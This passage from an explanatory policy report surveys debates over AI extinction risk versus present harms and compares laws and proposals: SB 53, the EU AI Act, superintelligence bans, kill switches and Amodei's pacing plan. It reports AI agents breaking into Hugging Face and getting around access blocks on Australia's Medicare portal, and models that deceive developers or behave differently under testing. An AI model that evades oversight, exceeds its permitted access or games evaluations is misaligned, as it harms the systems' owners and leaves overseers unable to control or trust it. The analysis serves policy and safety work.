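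They have since adjusted their emphasis. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't "losing sleep over it". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit laboratory whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. In its first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI agents perform on such work and on tasks with checkable answers.

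These tests are a real reason to doubt that a sudden leap is close. But MIRI mainly fears the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan now makes an exception for. His framework can guide policy on jobs and hospitals until such a discontinuity happens, but it can't show that one is unlikely.

### Present harms and corporate power first

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, starts with people whom AI has already hurt. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* quotes a speech Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave in London in November 2023. Harris said that some present harms, "to many people, also feel existential", and described people whom faulty or discriminatory systems had harmed. Governments needn't predict anything to help these people. The victims can testify, and a court or regulator can usually identify the company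 responsible.

Many in this camp see the companies themselves as the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. A few companies with enormous power over work and information could do lasting harm even if their AI systems obeyed them perfectly.

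The same critics often say that talk of extinction serves AI companies, because it might make their products look powerful to investors or justify rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Technology optimists make this charge too. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that everyone selling the story of humanity's end "is selling you something", and promises "the most magical age in human history" instead. But companies also use optimism to sell their products, so by that standard Messer's story is suspect too.

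Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly describing a $30 trillion market to investors, and Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its competitors adopt practices it already follows.

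Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Banks have supervisors like this, but only because governments require them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the company's employees, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose auditors failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment partly support his worry.

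Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, three months before Karpf's article, Amodei had proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. That answers the complaint that voluntary monitors have no power, though it leaves a company heavily involved in designing its own regulation. Amodei also rejects the suggestion that AI has a marketing problem. He says people worry because the risks are real, and that Anthropic has kept warning about them even when accused of hype and regulatory capture for doing so.

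A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit, and some who warn of extinction don't seem to. MIRI sells no AI and wants the AI companies stopped, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. The charge of self-interest is much stronger against the remedies that companies recommend, because a firm can shape the details in its own favour. People who think extinction is likely should therefore welcome Karpf's demand for independent regulators, since they have the most to lose from a weak regulator.

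Institutions with other priorities also receive outside funding. The Brookings commentary that advised putting urgent harms ahead of extinction discloses that Meta donates to Brookings. Brookings says the views are solely the authors', and nothing suggests otherwise. The fair approach in both cases is to check the argument.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes both their editorial and a *Washington Post* article in which critics called such fears closer to religion than research. If the editors were right, putting superintelligence first would do harm even before anyone passed a law, because victims of biased software or AI-generated pornography would get less attention.

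Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the US and one split between the US and Britain. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

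The extinction headlines worked as expected on fears of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings compared with the control group's:

| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically clear? |
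|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The results in the last column are corrected for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and chance alone could make three or four look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. Only one of the six ratings fell, and the fall didn't recur in the larger third study. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Hendrycks had made a similar point about the 2023 statement on extinction.

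So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make ordinary people care less about present harms, at least in the short run. Legislators may be different. Someone answering a survey can worry more about every risk at once, but a committee that has time for ten hearings and spends three on superintelligence has only seven left for everything else. The experiments also tested one brief exposure, whereas lobbyists and donors can press an issue for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

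*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, calls the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms "largely unsupported", partly because attention to those harms has held steady or grown as discussion of extinction has grown. This trend is encouraging but inconclusive, because ChatGPT's arrival drew more attention to AI generally, and present harms might have received even more of it if nobody had mentioned extinction.

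Institutions can stop working on one harm when they take up another. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias to focus on weapons and cyberattacks, so in that case nearer security threats displaced it, rather than extinction risk.

### One danger after another

Amodei has tried to avoid choosing one risk to drive policy. In June 2026 he said that cyber risks had already arrived, that biological ones might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. He thought governments should regulate each danger as it becomes clearer, while preparing to respond faster to the next. For now, he wanted them to treat frontier models like aircraft, which have to pass safety tests. Later models might need stricter control, more like nuclear material, but he didn't think governments should act on that possibility yet.

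He favored going step by step because laws written too early tend to regulate the wrong things. Anthropic had found this with its own voluntary safety policy. He warned that requirements that turn out to matter little could easily take up 95 percent of the effort under such a policy, while the biggest risks are left out. The company therefore supported only transparency laws in 2025, and binding tests a year later.

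The International AI Safety Report 2026 doesn't rank the threats or recommend policies, but its evidence suggests a similar order. Cyberattackers were already using AI, developers had added biological safeguards as a precaution, and existing systems still lacked the abilities that a severe loss of control would require. The report also describes the dilemma behind Amodei's approach: governments may lock in useless rules if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait for proof.

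The sequence lasted about three months. By September, Amodei had concluded that companies must slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control had become the priority before any biological disaster occurred. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. But he now thinks an extra year or two would be valuable, whereas in 2023 models were so weak that using a pause to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

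Soares had already objected to this kind of sequence, doubting that there was time to lead people step by step from familiar problems to superintelligence. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add that governments need years to build institutions that could govern transformative AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. Amodei's order may still be a sensible guide to when rules should take effect, but it's a poor guide to when governments should start hiring experts and drafting those rules.

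### Several answers from one institution

People at the same institution can reach quite different conclusions. In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, the Brookings Institution brought together scholars from across its departments for *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* The title contains two separate questions, since someone could believe in the threat and still doubt that regulation would help. In the same month, two other experts considered whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

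Brookings publications offer at least three answers. The July 2025 commentary put urgent harms first on the grounds that general intelligence was remote. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more concerned with whether democratic institutions or the companies that hold the power will write the rules, a question he raises in *The empty national AI policy framework*. In September he argued that AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want a path between self-regulation and strict approval of every powerful system before release, with a role for civil society and the people AI affects. Wheeler's question matters whichever risk policy puts first, because a company that writes its own rules could weaken those on both cyberattacks and superintelligence.

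### Facts, values and what governments can do

Some of these disagreements are factual, and evidence could settle them. The most important is whether failures we survive will give enough warning of one we wouldn't. If so, Vermeer's priorities and Amodei's sequence are both reasonable; otherwise, governments have to act on superintelligence before anyone can prove the danger. Another is whether AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, and by their own argument they would have reason to worry more if reviewers started accepting the agents' papers. The distraction claim is also factual, but a study of how committees and regulators spend their time would test it better than another survey of the public.

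Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Vermeer won't give up AI's benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe", but someone else could accept the same odds and choose to delay those benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan put great weight on people's freedom to build and publish software without government permission. Karpf and AI Now care about who holds power as well as how many people die, so a perfectly safe superintelligence controlled by one company would probably not satisfy them.

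The remaining disagreements are about what governments can do. A working paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argues that checking compliance would be much harder for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. It also argues that countries would comply according to their own interests, and that AI's benefits would make lasting restraint politically difficult. It therefore recommends shaping AI and strengthening resilience instead of trying to prevent AI's development.

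But weak government also makes resilience harder to achieve, because resilience requires improvements at thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies, many of which have put off basic repairs for years. With current methods, a limit on superintelligence would mean monitoring a much smaller number of enormous data centres, though rival countries would have to agree to it and a training method that needs less computing power could defeat it. Someone could therefore agree with Kapoor and Narayanan about the failings of the US government and still conclude that the limit is more achievable than resilience.

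## What governments and companies do about each risk, and where the measures conflict

Governments already require some companies to check their models for dangerous hacking ability, the ability to help make biological weapons, and signs that people could lose control of them. The main laws and institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union rely mostly on tests, plans and reports, and none forbids companies from building a superintelligence.

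### Laws and institutes already at work

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for all three dangers, but companies cooperate voluntarily and it can't block a release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in December 2025 that the Institute's role was to build an evidence base. When an MP asked how his department defined loss of control, he replied in writing in March 2026 that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the Institute was researching it.

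Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements. When the Commerce Department gave it that name in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10 trillion trillion calculations belongs in this group. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet those duties. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must still obey the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

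California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe in numbers. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
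- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests | Tests | Tests and research | Publishing what it finds |
| CAISI | Tests | Tests | Not among its stated priorities in 2025 | Advising companies |
| EU AI Act and code | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess it | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and orders to withdraw a model |
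| SB 53 | Companies must plan for it | Companies must plan for it | Companies must plan for it | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 uses the same legal category for a model that helps kill more than 50 people and one that causes human extinction. This does little harm in a law about plans and reports, because a company looking for ways its model could kill 50 people is also looking for ways it could kill millions.

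The law is weaker on reporting warning signs. A company must report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so only the deception clause could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

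A law's protection depends on where it applies as well as which dangers it lists. The EU's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, but the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system. SB 53 does cover internal use, by requiring companies to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks involved. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

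### Defining superintelligence in law

A law banning superintelligence has to define it clearly enough for a court to recognise one before it does any harm. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that tries to do this for Britain. ControlAI, the campaign group that wrote the bill, published a draft titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

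This definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a military cyber agent that could only hack might qualify if it hacked well enough. Models already in use probably don't qualify, but the "circumvent" requirement is easy to meet. OpenAI's agent got around the access blocks on a government portal in Australia. If it had done the same in Britain, a court would have had to decide whether it could also do *serious* damage.

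The draft applies more directly to current models through what it calls precursors. It lists four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Work designed to make an AI materially better at any of them would count as helping to develop a superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could lose 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. The draft also bans AI research by AI systems unless a person approves each important stage in advance. A company could comply by having staff sign off each of these stages, but their approval might become a formality.

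The bill has little chance of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek a global treaty during Britain's G20 presidency next year (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, although it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but backbench bills very rarely pass without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

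Sobel has also argued for an emergency shutdown power. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that proposal defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". An AI would have to be able to do all three, so this definition is narrower than the one in the bill and less likely to cover a current model.

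The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, is broader. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The second covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

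Because the bill uses the word "match", it would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence, and it might ban products people already use. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

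Del Schlangen makes a stronger version of this objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill also bans any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description, the bill would outlaw those models. The ban also covers possession, and someone who broke it recklessly but unintentionally could face prison.

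Sanders and Casar might accept much of this, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to their summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised hacking, which suggests that companies could repair some systems instead of destroying them. But people who only use AI at work would want the text to make this option clear.

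The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

The AI Kill Switch Act avoids most of these problems because it doesn't ban anything. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. The bill would deliberately cover current models, with little burden on the people who use them.

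A switch works only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI took eleven days to learn of the attack on Hugging Face. A switch also can't stop a copy that an AI or a thief has moved to someone else's computers. The House bill dates from 23 July. In September, the Senate blocked a similar measure, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, when he sought unanimous consent to advance it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

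MIRI's draft international agreement, from November 2025, defines a superintelligence as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No current model comes close. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, so the draft relies on things that inspectors can count. It would forbid training runs above about one trillion trillion calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. This limit would rule out training today's frontier models again. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, worth roughly half a million dollars, would have to register them and accept monitoring. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let someone build a dangerous AI below the limit. The United States and China would have to lead the agreement, which is still only a research group's proposal.

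### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's plan goes further than existing laws but stops short of a ban. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would still train models, but they would take longer to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

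Anthropic had already said in June that it would support a complete pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Amodei's third step has a similar difficulty, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips.

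His November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Governments or licensed outsiders test models, and can block internal training as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
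5. Models can't pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The first two would extend the law to the period before release, when the Hugging Face and Medicare attacks happened. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. If AI became so good at research that a company could use each generation of models to help build the next in 15 days, it could produce about 24 generations a year. A 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to 105 days and allow only three or four. At today's pace, with months between generations, the wait would matter much less. Older models could keep working during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The wait also wouldn't limit the size of each improvement, which is the purpose of the fifth principle.

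Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes later models more capable. In the example, that would still allow about 12 generations a year. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve alignment and the security of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

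Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if competitors didn't follow, and competitors have an incentive not to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports his point that six weeks is a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

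*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects mainly to the strategy behind the plan. Anthropic wants to lead the race so that others copy its safety practices, but leading also makes others race harder, and Mowshowitz considers those practices "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence, though companies might be expected to resist both points.

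Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both welcomed the general idea in September, as Karpf noted. Altman also accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with the idea too, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, did not. President Trump calls fears of a takeover a hoax, yet Amodei credits the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China and with an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

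The companies have found details harder to agree on. Altman has taken his staff through three proposals that the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own view in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company wants to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a series of steps, each with required safeguards.

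Amodei would limit how fast AI improves itself, while Altman would limit how far it gets ahead of people. Altman's limit is harder to apply because it needs a way to compare AI with people. Current models are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but METR rates them only borderline at designing useful tests of AI. A single score would hide that difference and wouldn't reveal a model's goals.

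### How far each measure reaches

The entries in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured how much most of these policies reduce any of the risks.

| Measure | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Useful | Useful | Limited, because a model may behave differently in tests or do harm before release |
| Securing weights | Keeps the best models from criminals | Keeps the best models from terrorists | Makes it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere |
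| Screening DNA orders | No effect | Strong | Blocks one means of attack |
| Early access for cyber defenders | Strong | Almost none | Protects some systems an AI might attack |
| Limits on open weights | Buys months | Keeps safeguards in place | Keeps models where someone can switch them off |
| Waiting period for AI-run research | Delays new abilities | Delays new abilities | Strongest when self-improvement is fast |
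| Halt | Stops new abilities on both sides | Leaves existing models in use | Strongest, if every country joins |

DNA screening is unusual in this list because it hardly conflicts with the other measures, but it is often done poorly. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Two years later, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Governments could require every seller to use such software without slowing AI research.

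### Where the measures pull against each other

The sharpest conflict is between a halt and cyber defence. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD because it was very good at hacking, the same skill attackers want. ControlAI's draft law would make it a crime to deliberately improve that skill. It would also require companies to manage more general abilities that might carry over to hacking, which could include programming. Such a law would make it hard for Anthropic to repeat its programme of early access for defenders with a better model.

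How much defenders would lose from a halt in AI development depends on who stops. If only American companies halted, foreign open-weight models would probably match today's best within months and then keep improving, while defenders who relied on American models fell behind. If the whole world halted, attackers would be limited to the same models as defenders. Those models can find only a limited number of flaws in existing software, and a flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the patch. A worldwide halt might therefore favour defenders eventually, though equipment that nobody updates would stay exposed.

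Misuse filters conflict with loss-of-control measures mainly because they draw attention away from them and give false reassurance. A filter checks whether a person is asking for something dangerous, so even a perfect one would have allowed the harmless request that led to the Medicare breach. Amodei makes the same distinction in his November essay, writing that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, whereas loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back.

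Anthropic's current pause on general releases, which will last until the company's misuse filters improve, shows the difference. The pause should keep new hacking abilities from criminals for a while, but the company can still use the unreleased models internally. The 14-day wait applies to internal use, with an exception for safety and security research. Someone has to decide what counts as safety research, and work that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more capable too.

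Developers also face a conflict over how obedient to make a model. A model that always obeys is easy to switch off, but anyone who steals it can use it for an attack. Training it to refuse harmful orders makes it harder to misuse, but also teaches it to overrule people in some situations. Developers need it to refuse to help make a virus but always stop when told to, and a model that learns this distinction in training may not apply it in new situations.

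Testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's break-ins began when testers told models to hack something. Without the tests, companies would not know what they were releasing, so it is better to isolate and monitor test systems as carefully as laboratories handle live viruses.

People who agree about the danger disagree about whether companies should publish their models' weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can strip out the safeguards against biological misuse. But outside researchers need access to a model's internal workings to study its goals, and a hospital may prefer to run a defensive model on its own computers instead of sending patient data to a company. Restricting only models above a certain level of capability would preserve much of the benefit of open weights, but that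 level would have to rise as defenders' needs grew. Otherwise, defenders would have weaker tools than attackers who ignore the law.
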